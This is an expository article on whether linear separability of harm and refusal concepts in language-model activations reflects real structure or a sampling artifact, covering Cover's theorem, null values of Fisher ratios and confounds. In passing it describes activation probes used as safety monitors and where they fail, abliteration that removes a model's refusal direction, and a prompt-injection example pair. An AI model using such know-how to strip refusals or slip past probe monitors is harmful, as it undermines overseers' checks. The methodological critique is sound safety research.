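# When the linear separability of safety concepts in model activations is a statistical artifact

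## What it means for two kinds of prompt to be separable in a model's activations

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces the next word. Researchers compare the activations for two kinds of prompt, such as requests for help with a crime and ordinary requests. They often find a flat boundary, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line on paper, with all the prompts of one kind on one side and all the prompts of the other kind on the other. Papers in AI safety commonly take such a boundary as evidence that the model represents a concept such as harm, truth or the need to refuse.

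This inference can fail when there are too few prompts. Each list holds thousands of numbers, but the prompt sets often hold only a few dozen items. With so few points in so large a space, the two groups can be perfectly separable and score as far apart even when their labels are meaningless. Whether this has happened in a given study depends on how the researchers fitted the boundary, which score they reported and what they compared it with.

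### An experiment with 48 prompts

Suppose a researcher writes 24 harmful prompts and 24 harmless ones. A typical pair, from *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026), is "How do I build an explosive device at home?" and "How do I build a birdhouse at home?" *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) used the same number of prompts in a real experiment, with 24 on topics that are politically sensitive in China and 24 matched controls.

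The model cuts each prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of $d$ numbers for every token. The lists pass through a series of layers, a few dozen in a small model, and each layer updates them. An activation is the list for one token position at one layer. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba and one of the nine that Frank probed, $d$ is 4,096. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token, because that is the only position where the model has processed the whole prompt. This gives the experiment 48 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

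The simplest way to look for a boundary is to average. If $\mu_1$ is the mean activation of the harmful prompts and $\mu_0$ that of the harmless ones, the mean-difference direction is

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Each prompt gets a score, $\hat v \cdot x$, which measures how far its activation $x$ lies along the mean-difference direction. The alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in $x$ by a weight, adds the results and an offset $b$, and predicts "harmful" if the total $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero. A fitting procedure chooses the weights so that the predictions match the labels. Frank used ridge regression, and Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used logistic regression. Both methods penalise large weights. The mean-difference direction depends only on the two averages, whereas a probe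 can adjust every weight to the particular prompts in the set. Wu and Wei's last-token probe for a 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 weights.

Two sets of points are linearly separable if some choice of $w$ and $b$ defines a plane with all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. Separability here is a property of these 48 points, and it requires only that one such plane exist.

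Researchers then report accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side of the boundary. AUROC, which needs no fixed threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. With 24 prompts in each class, there are 576 harmful–harmless pairs, and a direction that orders 570 of them correctly has an AUROC of about 0.99. Two sets are linearly separable exactly when some direction has an AUROC of 1 on them.

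Accuracy and AUROC can each be measured on the prompts used to fit the probe or on held-out prompts, and this choice matters more than which of the two metrics is used. Frank first scored the probe on the same 48 prompts used to fit it, and it got 100% at every layer examined in all nine models. A probe separating eight food prompts from eight technology prompts also got 100%. Frank concludes that accuracy on the fitted prompts has no diagnostic value at this sample size, and ranks it lowest of four grades of evidence, below success on held-out prompts, interventions on the model and analysis of failures.

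Frank left out one political topic at a time (Tibet, for example), fitted the probe on the other five and tested it on the missing one. Average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. However, those figures come from each model's best layer, which was chosen using the same test results, so the test prompts were held out from fitting the probe but not from choosing the layer. When Frank averaged over a band of layers set in advance, accuracy fell only slightly in most models, but in GLM-4 it fell from 94.8% to 78.8%.

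### Three scores that share a name

Accuracy and AUROC both reach their maximum once the two classes are fully separated, so they can't show how much farther apart the classes are. For that, papers report a "Fisher ratio" or a "separation". The first is named after the statistician R. A. Fisher, who compared the distance between two groups with the spread within them. At least three different formulas go by these names. Below, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, $\Sigma$ is their average, and the trace of a covariance matrix, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the variances in all $d$ dimensions.

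(a) The trace ratio divides the squared distance between the means by the total variance within the classes:

$$F_{\text{trace}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0}.$$

(b) The separation score looks only along the mean-difference direction. It divides the distance between the class means by the standard deviation of the prompts' scores $\hat v \cdot x$ within a class, with $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ for the two classes:

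$$s = \frac{\hat v \cdot \mu_1 - \hat v \cdot \mu_0}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2)/2}}.$$

(c) The maximised ratio searches every direction for the one that separates best. This is what Fisher's discriminant finds, and the result is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means:

$$F_{\max} = \max_{w} \frac{\bigl(w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\bigr)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w} = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

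The three scores can have very different values on the same data. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, each with a within-class variance of 1, and the class means differ by 4 units along one dimension, the separation score is 4 and the maximised ratio is 16. The trace ratio is only 0.002, because its denominator includes the variance in the 4,095 dimensions where the means are the same. Raising the variance of one of those dimensions to 4,097 halves the trace ratio but doesn't change the other two scores.

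Some papers use variants of the trace ratio. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) divides the trace of the between-class scatter by that of the within-class scatter. Under the usual definitions, this equals half of $F_{\text{trace}}$ when the two classes are the same size. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, averages the variances over dimensions instead of summing them, which makes its result $d$ times as large as $F_{\text{trace}}$. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracks $\sqrt{2F_{\text{trace}}}$ from layer to layer.

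*Emotion2Skill* argues that the trace ratio is a fair guide to separability. It assumes that both classes are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, in which case the trace ratio rises and falls with the Mahalanobis distance. Henry points out that real activations violate this assumption, since a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the total variance. Two layers with the same trace ratio can therefore differ in how well the best plane would divide the two classes. Henry still uses the trace ratio because the alternative, the maximised ratio, requires inverting $\Sigma$, and an estimate of $\Sigma$ from few prompts is too unstable to invert without a correction. With 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate has no inverse.

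For this reason, a ratio reported without its formula is hard to interpret. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) report a Fisher ratio of 2.65 between harmful and harmless requests, which they describe in words as the difference between class means over the variance within classes. If this is a trace ratio, the means are at least 2.3 standard deviations apart along the mean-difference direction, and probably much further. If it is the square of a separation score, the means are only 1.6 standard deviations apart and the two classes overlap considerably.

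### Why safety researchers rely on these scores

The most practical use of probes is monitoring. The model already computes its activations, so a probe that reads them adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. Wu and Wei call safety probes a standard tool and measured their AUROC on 20 models, with a separate test set of 36,000 examples for each task. A monitor has to work on new prompts, so its builders have good reason to test it on prompts that weren't in its training data. Even so, Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

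Other researchers use separation to argue about where and how a model represents something. Itai and colleagues' value of 2.65 comes from 64 pairs of prompts in a model with 2,560 dimensions, and is the highest of any layer, reached at layer 21. They note that steering the model, or adding a direction to its activations to change its behaviour, works best in roughly the same layers. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, pick the layer where safe and unsafe texts separate most and conclude that one direction there encodes the distinction. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, plotted activations for prompts about pleasant and unpleasant situations. In the last layer, they saw distinct clusters only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions,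 and probe accuracy on held-out prompts was higher in the wider models. They infer that abstract concepts need a large activation space, but the wider models were also bigger and differently trained, so width may not be the cause.

A third group of papers uses separation to check whether a model's safety training is intact. Anyone can download an open model, remove its tendency to refuse and upload the result under a similar name. One common method, abliteration, finds the direction in activation space associated with refusal and edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it. Messenger built a scanner that computes the separation score on 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts and passes a model if its lowest score exceeds 3.5. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) combines the gap between harmful and benign activations with a measure of edits to the weights.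 *Q-realign* (2026) describes high separability of benign and malicious inputs as characteristic of aligned models, and reports that fine-tuning reduces it while harmful answers become more frequent.

### Three questions behind one score

Messenger's scanner gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, a separation score of 5.67 for harmful content. The paper draws three conclusions from scores of this kind: that the two classes are "extremely unlikely to overlap by chance" at a score of 4, that the pairs isolate harmfulness from other differences, and that safety training created the separation. These are separate claims, and a single score is not enough to establish any of them.

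For two bell-shaped groups and a direction fixed in advance, a score of 4 is impressive, because only about 2% of each group lies beyond the midpoint. But the scanner computes its direction from the same 32 prompts it then scores, and picks the layer with the highest score. This procedure gives a score above zero even when the classes do not differ, so 5.67 should be compared with the scores that arbitrary labels produce. Messenger acknowledges an upward bias and recommends reporting the lower end of a 95% interval, computed by redrawing the 16 pairs at random 1,000 times. For another Llama model, that interval runs from 3.64 to 7.95, entirely below the reported score of 8.37. Reporting the lower end is sensible, but every redraw keeps the true labels, so the interval measures how much the score depends on the choice of pairs. It does not show how high the score would be with arbitrary labels.

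Two kinds of prompt can be separable because of something other than the concept being studied. The explosive and birdhouse prompts differ in little besides the object, but the scanner's example for prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions, is much looser. It pairs an order to ignore all previous instructions with a polite request to summarise a document, so a plane that divides prompts like these may be tracking tone or topic. Wu and Wei found that the words alone predict the label on many public safety datasets, and that probes come close to a perfect AUROC on some of them after 32 labelled examples. They therefore built pairs that share all their text except the part that decides the label. On their true and false statements, probes stayed near chance with few labels for every Qwen2.5 model they tested. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier predicted from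 raw activations which dataset a prompt came from, with 86% to 89% accuracy depending on the layer. A study that takes its harmful prompts from one dataset and its harmless ones from another could thus find a clean separation that has little to do with harm. Even when the prompts differ only in content, "harmful" and "something this model would refuse" are separate ideas. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* therefore claims only that the activation gap shows that a refusal mechanism is present, and leaves open whether the model is harmless.

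Messenger has better evidence that training created the separation, because the paper compares related models on the same prompts. Two Llama models without instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, score 0.69 and 0.48, while their tuned counterparts score 5.67 and 8.37. Instruction tuning teaches much more than safety, so this contrast alone does not show that safety training is responsible. But two models from the Dolphin series, tuned on data without refusals, score below 1.4, which favours Messenger's reading. Other models fit it less well. A standard instruction-tuned Mistral model scores 1.39. An "uncensored" Llama variant scores 5.45 yet complies with 97% of harmful requests, so whatever separates its classes does not make it refuse.

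In the strict sense, an artifact is a sampling artifact, meaning separation that would also appear if the same few points were labeled arbitrarily. It comes from the number of prompts, the number of dimensions and the freedom of the fitting procedure, and we can calculate how often to expect it. A confound is a property such as wording, format or topic that differs between the classes along with the concept and can itself produce the separation. Separation caused by a confound is real, in that it reappears on new prompts from the same sources, and a probe can use it to reach high held-out accuracy. Collecting ten times as many prompts in the same way will shrink a sampling artifact but won't remove a confound.

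## Counting theory: how often arbitrary labels can be separated by a plane

There are $2^{48}$ (about 281 trillion) ways to label 48 prompts "harmful" or "harmless". A perfect split under the true labels means less when planes can separate a larger share of these labelings.

For 48 activations from Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, the share of labelings that a plane can separate is 100%. A linear classifier separates the prompts perfectly if its weights $w$ and offset $b$ satisfy $w \cdot x_i + b = y_i$ for every prompt $i$, where $x_i$ is the prompt's activation and $y_i$ is $+1$ for a harmful prompt and $-1$ for a harmless one. These 48 equations in 4,097 unknowns have a solution for any choice of signs unless some of the equations are redundant, so a perfect classifier exists for every labeling. This is enough to explain Frank's 100% accuracy on the fitted prompts, and researchers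 who shuffle the labels of real activations also get 100%.

The argument works only when there are at least as many unknowns as prompts. When there are more prompts than unknowns, some labelings are separable and others aren't, and a theorem from the 1960s gives the exact number of separable ones.

### Cover's theorem

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied simple devices that classify their inputs in the same way as a linear probe. Take planes through the origin first, which amounts to a probe without an offset. Suppose that $N$ points in $d$ dimensions are in general position, meaning that no $d$ of them are linearly dependent. Then the number of labelings that some plane through the origin separates is

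$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The journal version appeared in 1965, and the result is usually cited with that date as Cover's function-counting theorem. Cover and Efron's *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (1967) traces the count back to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

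The proof adds one point at a time. In a two-dimensional example, the origin is at the centre of a clock face and points A, B and C are at 12, 1 and 2 o'clock. A line through the centre can separate the two labels in six of the eight possible labelings. The other two give B one label and A and C the other, and they fail because no line through the centre has B alone on one side.

A fourth point, D, goes at 3 o'clock. Each of the six labelings of A, B and C extends to at least one labeling of all four points, because a line that produces it also puts D on one side or the other. A labeling extends in two ways only if one such line puts D on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. Rotating the first line into the second without mislabeling A, B or C moves it across D, so some line that produces the labeling must pass exactly through D. The only line through the centre and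 D is horizontal, and A, B and C all lie above it. So only "all positive" and "all negative" extend in two ways, which gives 6 + 2 = 8 separable labelings out of 16.

The same steps work in any number of dimensions. A labeling of the old points extends in two ways exactly when some separating plane passes through the new point. To count those labelings, flatten the space along the direction of the new point. This leaves $d-1$ dimensions, in which $C(N,d-1)$ labelings are separable. Hence

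$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

A single point has two labelings, both separable. Applying the rule repeatedly from this case gives the sum in the theorem, just as Pascal's triangle gives the binomial coefficients.

Most probes have an offset. Cover included it by adding a coordinate fixed at 1 to every point, so that the offset becomes one more weight. Any plane in $d$ dimensions then corresponds to a plane through the origin in $d+1$ dimensions, and the count becomes $C(N,d+1)$. In two dimensions, for example, a line that need not pass through the origin can separate 14 of the 16 labelings of a square's corners. In the other two, each diagonal pair of corners shares a class and the two pairs have different classes.

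### The count as a probability

Dividing by the $2^N$ possible labelings gives the share that a plane with an offset can separate:

$$P(N,d) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

This share equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. For 48 prompts, which correspond to 47 tosses, the shares are as follows.

| Dimensions $d$ | Share of labelings of 48 points that a plane separates |
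|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% (about 1 in 20,000) |
| 16 | 2% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 30 | 98% |
| 47 or more | 100% |

No current language model has activations with only 10 dimensions, but researchers sometimes reduce activations to a few principal components before fitting a probe. A perfect split of 48 prompts on ten components would be hard to get by chance if they chose the components without using the labels. The count also includes lopsided labelings, such as 47 prompts against 1, which are easier to separate than even ones. For an experiment with 24 prompts in each class, the separable shares for fewer than 47 dimensions should therefore be a little lower than in the table.

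J. G. Wendel derived the same sum in 1962 for a problem without labels. He showed that if $N$ random points are scattered symmetrically around the origin, the chance that they all lie on one side of some plane through it is $C(N,d)/2^N$. As Cover and Efron explain, each point is as likely to fall at $x$ as at $-x$, and moving it from one to the other has the same effect on the problem as switching its label. The chance that all the points lie on one side of some plane through the origin is therefore the same as the chance that such a plane separates randomly labeled points.

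### Why the threshold is at two points per dimension

For planes through the origin, exactly half of all labelings are separable when $N = 2d$, because $2d-1$ coin tosses are as likely to show at most $d-1$ heads as to show $d$ or more. An offset shifts the halfway point by one dimension, so it falls at 23 in the table instead of 24. Cover proposed $2d$ as the natural capacity of a linear classifier, or two points per adjustable weight. If we add randomly labeled points until no plane separates them, the largest separable number has the same distribution as the number of coin tosses needed to get $d$ heads. Its mean and median are both $2d$.

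The transition sharpens as $N$ grows, because the number of heads in $N-1$ tosses typically strays from its average by about $\sqrt{N}/2$, a shrinking fraction of $N$. With 48 points, the share rises from 2% to 98% as $d$ goes from 16 to 30, or from a third of $N$ to five-eighths of it. With 4,800 points, the same rise happens between about 2,330 and 2,470 dimensions, or from 48.5% to 51.5% of $N$. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) restates the limiting result, in which the share is 1 if $d/N$ is above one half and 0 if it is below. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast this limit is approached for normally distributed points. If $d$ is above $(N-1)/2$ by a fixed percentage, the share of labelings that fail is exponentially small in $N$. If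 $d$ is below it by a fixed percentage, finding enough separable labelings by random guessing takes exponentially many tries.

If a model has 4,096 dimensions and its activations are in general position, half of all possible labelings of 8,194 prompts are separable. Almost every labeling of 7,500 prompts is separable, and almost no labeling of 9,000 is. Itai and colleagues' 128 prompts in 2,560 dimensions, and Messenger's 32 prompts per concept, are well within the range where every labeling is separable.

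The stochastic separation theorems concern separating a single point, or a small cluster, from the rest of a set, which is useful for correcting individual errors of an AI system without disturbing its other outputs. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) shows that the dimension only needs to be well above the logarithm of the number of points, provided the distribution has no heavy tails and doesn't concentrate much probability in a small volume. In one of its examples, with 100 dimensions, Fisher's discriminant can separate each of about 900 random points from all the others with 99% probability. Splitting a set into two arbitrary halves is much harder. For 900 points in 100 dimensions, Cover's formula gives a share of separable labelings below one in $10^{100}$. A small ratio of $\log N$ to $d$ is therefore no reason to expect two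 classes of prompts to separate by chance.

### Prompts that are not in general position

When the plane can have an offset, points are in general position if no $d+1$ of them lie on a common plane (in two dimensions, no three on a line). Random points from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability 1. Prompts are less random, and whenever the condition fails, Cover's formula overestimates the number of separable labelings.

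The simplest case in which no plane can separate the labels is when two prompts have the same activation and opposite labels. Chat models typically wrap each request in a template that ends with the same tokens. At the embedding stage, before the model has passed any information between positions, the last-token activation is therefore identical for every prompt, and no probe can tell them apart.

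Templates within the prompts cause a subtler failure. Suppose that a researcher combines two sentence frames, $a$ and $b$, with two objects, 1 and 2, and that each activation is simply the sum of a frame part and an object part. Then

$$x_{a1} + x_{b2} = x_{a2} + x_{b1},$$

so the four activations are the corners of a parallelogram, however many dimensions the model has. As with the square, no plane separates a labeling that puts opposite corners together. In a real model the parts are unlikely to add up exactly. The four points would then sit slightly off a common flat sheet, and a separating plane would exist, but it would pass very close to all of them.

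Larger sets of activations can also occupy only a small part of the space. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) replaces Cover's assumption with two numbers that describe the data. The rank $r$ is the number of dimensions the points span. The Kruskal rank $s$ is the largest number such that every $s$ of the points are linearly independent. If $s = r$, exactly $C(N,r)$ labelings are separable by planes through the origin. If $s$ is smaller, the number lies strictly between $C(N,s)$ and $C(N,r)$. For example, if four vectors span three dimensions and one vector is the sum of two others, the bounds are 8 and 14 and the true count is 12.

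These bounds depend on how many dimensions the activations span, not on the dimension of the surrounding space. If the 48 activations from Qwen3-8B all lay in a flat 20-dimensional slice of the 4,096 dimensions, at most 19% of labelings would be separable. The slice has to be flat because a curved surface can span more dimensions than it has. A circle is a one-dimensional curve that spans two dimensions, a coil spans three, and a curve that keeps turning in new directions can span any number. Häberle and Bölcskei find that data spread across more directions have more separable labelings. They divide a dataset into components and show that its capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. Evidence that activations lie on a low-dimensional surface therefore doesn't show that arbitrary labels could not be separated.

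In *RAPTOR*, a paper on logistic probes, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that real probing data were linearly separable in most of the cases they tested. They used training activations from six datasets, on subjects including sarcasm, hate speech and film reviews, at 28 layers each. They fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a plane with a wide gap on both sides, and penalised errors so heavily that avoiding them took priority over widening the gap. It made no errors in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer, ranging from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a set of factual claims, to all 28 for sarcasm. A perceptron, a simpler procedure that corrects its weights after each mistake, reached zero errors in 144 combinations.

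Some of the fits stopped before they had converged, so Gao and colleagues treat the test as a diagnostic, not as proof. This mostly affects the 16 failures, where the search may have missed a separating plane that exists. Finding a plane that makes no errors is enough to show that the classes are separable. A more serious limitation here is that the test used the true labels. The classes may have been separable because the activations have many dimensions, because the classes really differ, or both.

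### How a true difference moves the threshold

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out how these two causes combine. They started from a problem with logistic regression, which chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If a plane separates the classes, scaling up its weights always makes the labels more probable, so no finite set of weights is best. Unpenalised logistic regression therefore has a finite solution exactly when no plane separates the classes. Gao and colleagues penalise large weights in their probes so that a finite solution exists even when the data are separable.

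Candès and Sur assume that the points are normally distributed and that the log-odds of the positive label are $\beta_0 + x \cdot \beta$. The strength of the true difference is $\gamma_0$, the standard deviation of $x \cdot \beta$, and $\beta_0$ controls the balance between the classes. As $N$ and $d$ grow together, the data are almost certain to be separable if $d/N$ is above a threshold $h$ and almost certain to overlap if it is below. For balanced classes,

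$$h(\gamma_0) = \min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(tV - Z)_+^2\bigr],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $V$ is a point's standardised position along the true direction multiplied by its label ($+1$ or $-1$), and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. When the labels are arbitrary, $V$ is also a standard normal variable. The expectation is then $(1+t^2)/2$, which is smallest at $t = 0$, and the threshold is 1/2, as in Cover's theorem. When there is a true difference, $V$ is usually positive. A negative $t$ then makes $tV - Z$ negative more often, which lowers the expectation and with it the threshold. As the difference grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero.

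Uneven classes also lower the threshold for arbitrary labels, to $d/N = 0.255$ at a 90/10 split. In simulations with 4,000 points, every dataset with that split was separable when $d/N$ was above 0.28, and none was when it was below 0.24. So if only one prompt in ten is harmful, arbitrary labels with that split can be perfectly separated using about half as many dimensions as balanced classes would need. Perfect separation of the fitted prompts is informative when $d/N$ is well below the threshold for arbitrary labels with the same class balance, but above that threshold it is expected whether or not there is a true difference.

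The covariance of the points doesn't affect the threshold, as long as they vary at least a little in every direction. Stretching or squeezing the space turns planes into planes, so a cloud with nearly all its variance in a few directions is exactly as separable as one with equal variance in every direction. Effective dimension, which measures how concentrated the variance is, affects separation scores but not this count. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the result from normal to elliptical distributions, and from logistic regression to many other models with two outcomes.

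### Margin and new prompts

These counts don't measure the margin, which is the distance between the plane and the nearest point. A labeling counts as separable even if the gap between the classes is tiny.

The counts are also a poor guide to accuracy on new prompts. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two planes that both separate the existing points put it on different sides. For arbitrary labels, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is $C(N,d)/C(N,d+1)$, which equals 1 whenever $N$ is no larger than $d$. So with 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, some classifiers that fit the training prompts perfectly would label a new prompt harmful, and others would label it harmless. With four prompts per dimension, the probability of ambiguity is still about a third when $d$ is large. But points of the same kind tend to cluster, and training procedures tend to place the plane midway between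 the classes. Cover's calculation leaves out both effects, which help real classifiers. A probe can therefore do well on new prompts even when its training data leave every new point ambiguous.

Two of Gao and colleagues' datasets, one of statements about cities and one of hate speech, were each separable at 26 of 28 layers. On held-out examples, their probes at the best layer correctly classified 98.8% to 99.9% of the statements about cities, depending on the model, but only 74% to 79% of the examples in the hate speech dataset.

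## Probability theory: how large separation scores are when there is no difference

Two random draws of 24 prompts from the same source will have different average activations. All three Fisher ratios grow with the distance between those averages, so none of them is zero when the labels are meaningless. The values a score takes when the classes don't differ make up its null distribution, and an observed score is evidence of a difference only if it is well above them. These values are small for the trace ratio in any number of dimensions, but they can be very large for the separation score and the maximised ratio.

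Suppose each class has $n$ prompts and all $N = 2n$ activations are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. From here on, $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix of that distribution, and $S$ is the estimate a researcher gets by averaging the covariance matrices of the two classes. As before, $v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the difference between the class averages.

In a single dimension with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ draws has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The difference between two independent averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. Since the difference is zero on average, $2\sigma^2/n$ is also the average of its square. Adding up all $d$ dimensions gives

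$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v \rVert^2 = \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma.$$

If each of 4,096 dimensions has a variance of 1 and $n = 24$, the class averages differ by only about 0.29 in a typical dimension, but the distance between them across all dimensions is about 18.5.

### The trace ratio averages about 1/n

The numerator of the trace ratio is $\lVert v \rVert^2$, which averages $(2/n)\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. The denominator adds the total variances of the two classes, so it averages $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. Dividing one by the other,

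$$F_{\text{trace}} \approx \frac{(2/n)\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The number of dimensions cancels, so with 24 prompts per class, arbitrary labels give a trace ratio of about 0.04 whether the activations have 10 dimensions or 4,096. If the classes have different sizes, $n_1$ and $n_0$, the null value is the average of $1/n_1$ and $1/n_0$. A true difference adds to the null value, so subtracting the null value ($1/n$ for classes of equal size) from an observed ratio roughly corrects for sampling.

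The trace ratio varies less from one labeling to another in higher dimensions. When all $d$ dimensions have equal variance, its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2/d}$ times its mean, which is 45% of the mean in 10 dimensions and 2% in 4,096.

The null value of the trace ratio depends on the variant. For $K$ classes of $n$ prompts, the ratio in *Emotion2Skill* averages about $(K-1)/(Kn)$ when the classes do not differ, which is $1/(2n)$ for two classes. The variant that averages the variances over dimensions has a null value of $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 24 prompts per class in 4,096 dimensions, that is 171.

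Henry plots $\sqrt{2F_{\text{trace}}}$ against depth and treats each peak as a region where the model forms a concept. The method scores the peaks but applies no significance threshold, so even slight peaks count as "gentle" regions. If the labels were arbitrary, the curve would sit at about $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.14 with 100 prompts per class. A peak that barely rises above that level could be due to the choice of prompts. Chance can also produce a smooth peak, because each layer adds to the output of the one before, so a chance difference at one layer carries over to the next.

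### The separation score depends on the effective dimension

When a researcher scores the same prompts that defined the mean-difference direction, the null value of the separation score takes four steps to derive.

(i) The distance between the averages along $\hat v$ is $\hat v \cdot v = \lVert v \rVert$. Its square averages $(2/n)\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$.

(ii) The within-class variance along $\hat v$ is $\hat v^\top S\,\hat v$. In Gaussian samples, the sample means are independent of the spread around them, so this variance equals the true variance on average, $\hat v^\top \Sigma\,\hat v = v^\top \Sigma\, v / \lVert v \rVert^2$.

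(iii) The average of $v^\top \Sigma\, v$ is $(2/n)\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$. Dividing by the average of $\lVert v \rVert^2$ gives a variance along $\hat v$ of about $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. This exceeds the average variance per dimension if the variances are unequal, because chance differences are largest where the activations vary most, so $\hat v$ tends to point that way.

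(iv) Dividing the result of (i) by that of (iii),

$$s^2 \approx \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2} = \frac{2\,d_{\text{eff}}}{n}, \qquad s \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_{\text{eff}}}{n}}.$$

The quantity $d_{\text{eff}} = (\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$ is the participation ratio, a common measure of effective dimension. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, it equals $k$. If a few directions have most of the variance, it is close to the number of those directions, no matter how many dimensions the model has.

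With 16 prompts per class, the null score is about 22.6 standard deviations when the effective dimension is 4,096, 3.5 when it is 98, and 1.1 when it is 10. A score of 3.5, the pass mark of Messenger's scanner, could therefore be impressive or unremarkable, depending on the effective dimension. When all 4,096 dimensions have equal variance, about 95% of arbitrary labelings score between 18 and 30.

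At that effective dimension, a real difference barely changes the score. If the true class means are 4 standard deviations apart, the squared score is about $4^2 + 512$, and the score rises from 22.6 to 23.0. On new prompts, the same direction would separate the classes by only about 0.7 standard deviations, because most of its length is noise. The chance contribution falls below one standard deviation only when $n$ exceeds $2d_{\text{eff}}$, which is 8,192 prompts per class.

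The effective dimension also affects comparisons between layers. If the variance is more evenly spread at layer 20 than at layer 10, arbitrary labels will score higher at layer 20, and a search for the layer with the best separation score will be biased towards layer 20. The trace ratio doesn't have this bias, since its null value is $1/n$ at every layer. This is a reason to use it to compare layers, as *Emotion2Skill* does.

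*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the separation score, under the name $d'$, to predict how well steering will work. Steering tends to work better for behaviours with a higher $d'$ along the mean-difference line. Sampling could inflate every $d'$, but inflation that is the same for all behaviours wouldn't produce this correlation, so the correlation is better evidence than any single value of $d'$.

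### Two problems with estimating the null score

The formula uses the true covariance matrix, which a researcher with few prompts doesn't have. With two classes, 32 activations can vary around their class means in at most 30 directions, so the effective dimension of the estimated covariance matrix $S$ cannot exceed 30. If the true effective dimension is 98, the estimate will be about 23. Putting 23 into the formula gives a null score of 1.7, about half the correct value of 3.5.

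The formula is also unreliable when one direction dominates. Suppose one direction has half of the total variance and 4,095 others share the rest equally. The effective dimension is then 4, and for 16 prompts per class the formula gives a null score of 0.7. Most arbitrary labelings score below 1, but sometimes the two averages happen to agree along the dominant direction, and $\hat v$ then points into the other 4,095 dimensions, where the spread is small. These labelings score so high that they raise the overall average to about 1.7, and about 8% of labelings exceed 3.5. A low effective dimension therefore doesn't rule out a high score by chance.

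### The maximised ratio and data piling

With few prompts, the search behind the maximised ratio can find a direction with no spread at all.

The deviations of $n$ prompts from their average sum to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. Two classes of 24 prompts therefore vary around their own averages in at most 46 dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that leaves at least 4,050 in which prompts of the same class don't differ. Along any direction in this remaining space, all 24 "harmful" prompts have the same score, and so do all 24 "harmless" ones. The class averages almost certainly differ along some of these directions, which gives a positive distance with zero spread, so the ratio of distance to spread has no upper limit. This happens whenever $d$ exceeds $N-2$ and the points are in general position, even if the distribution isn't Gaussian.

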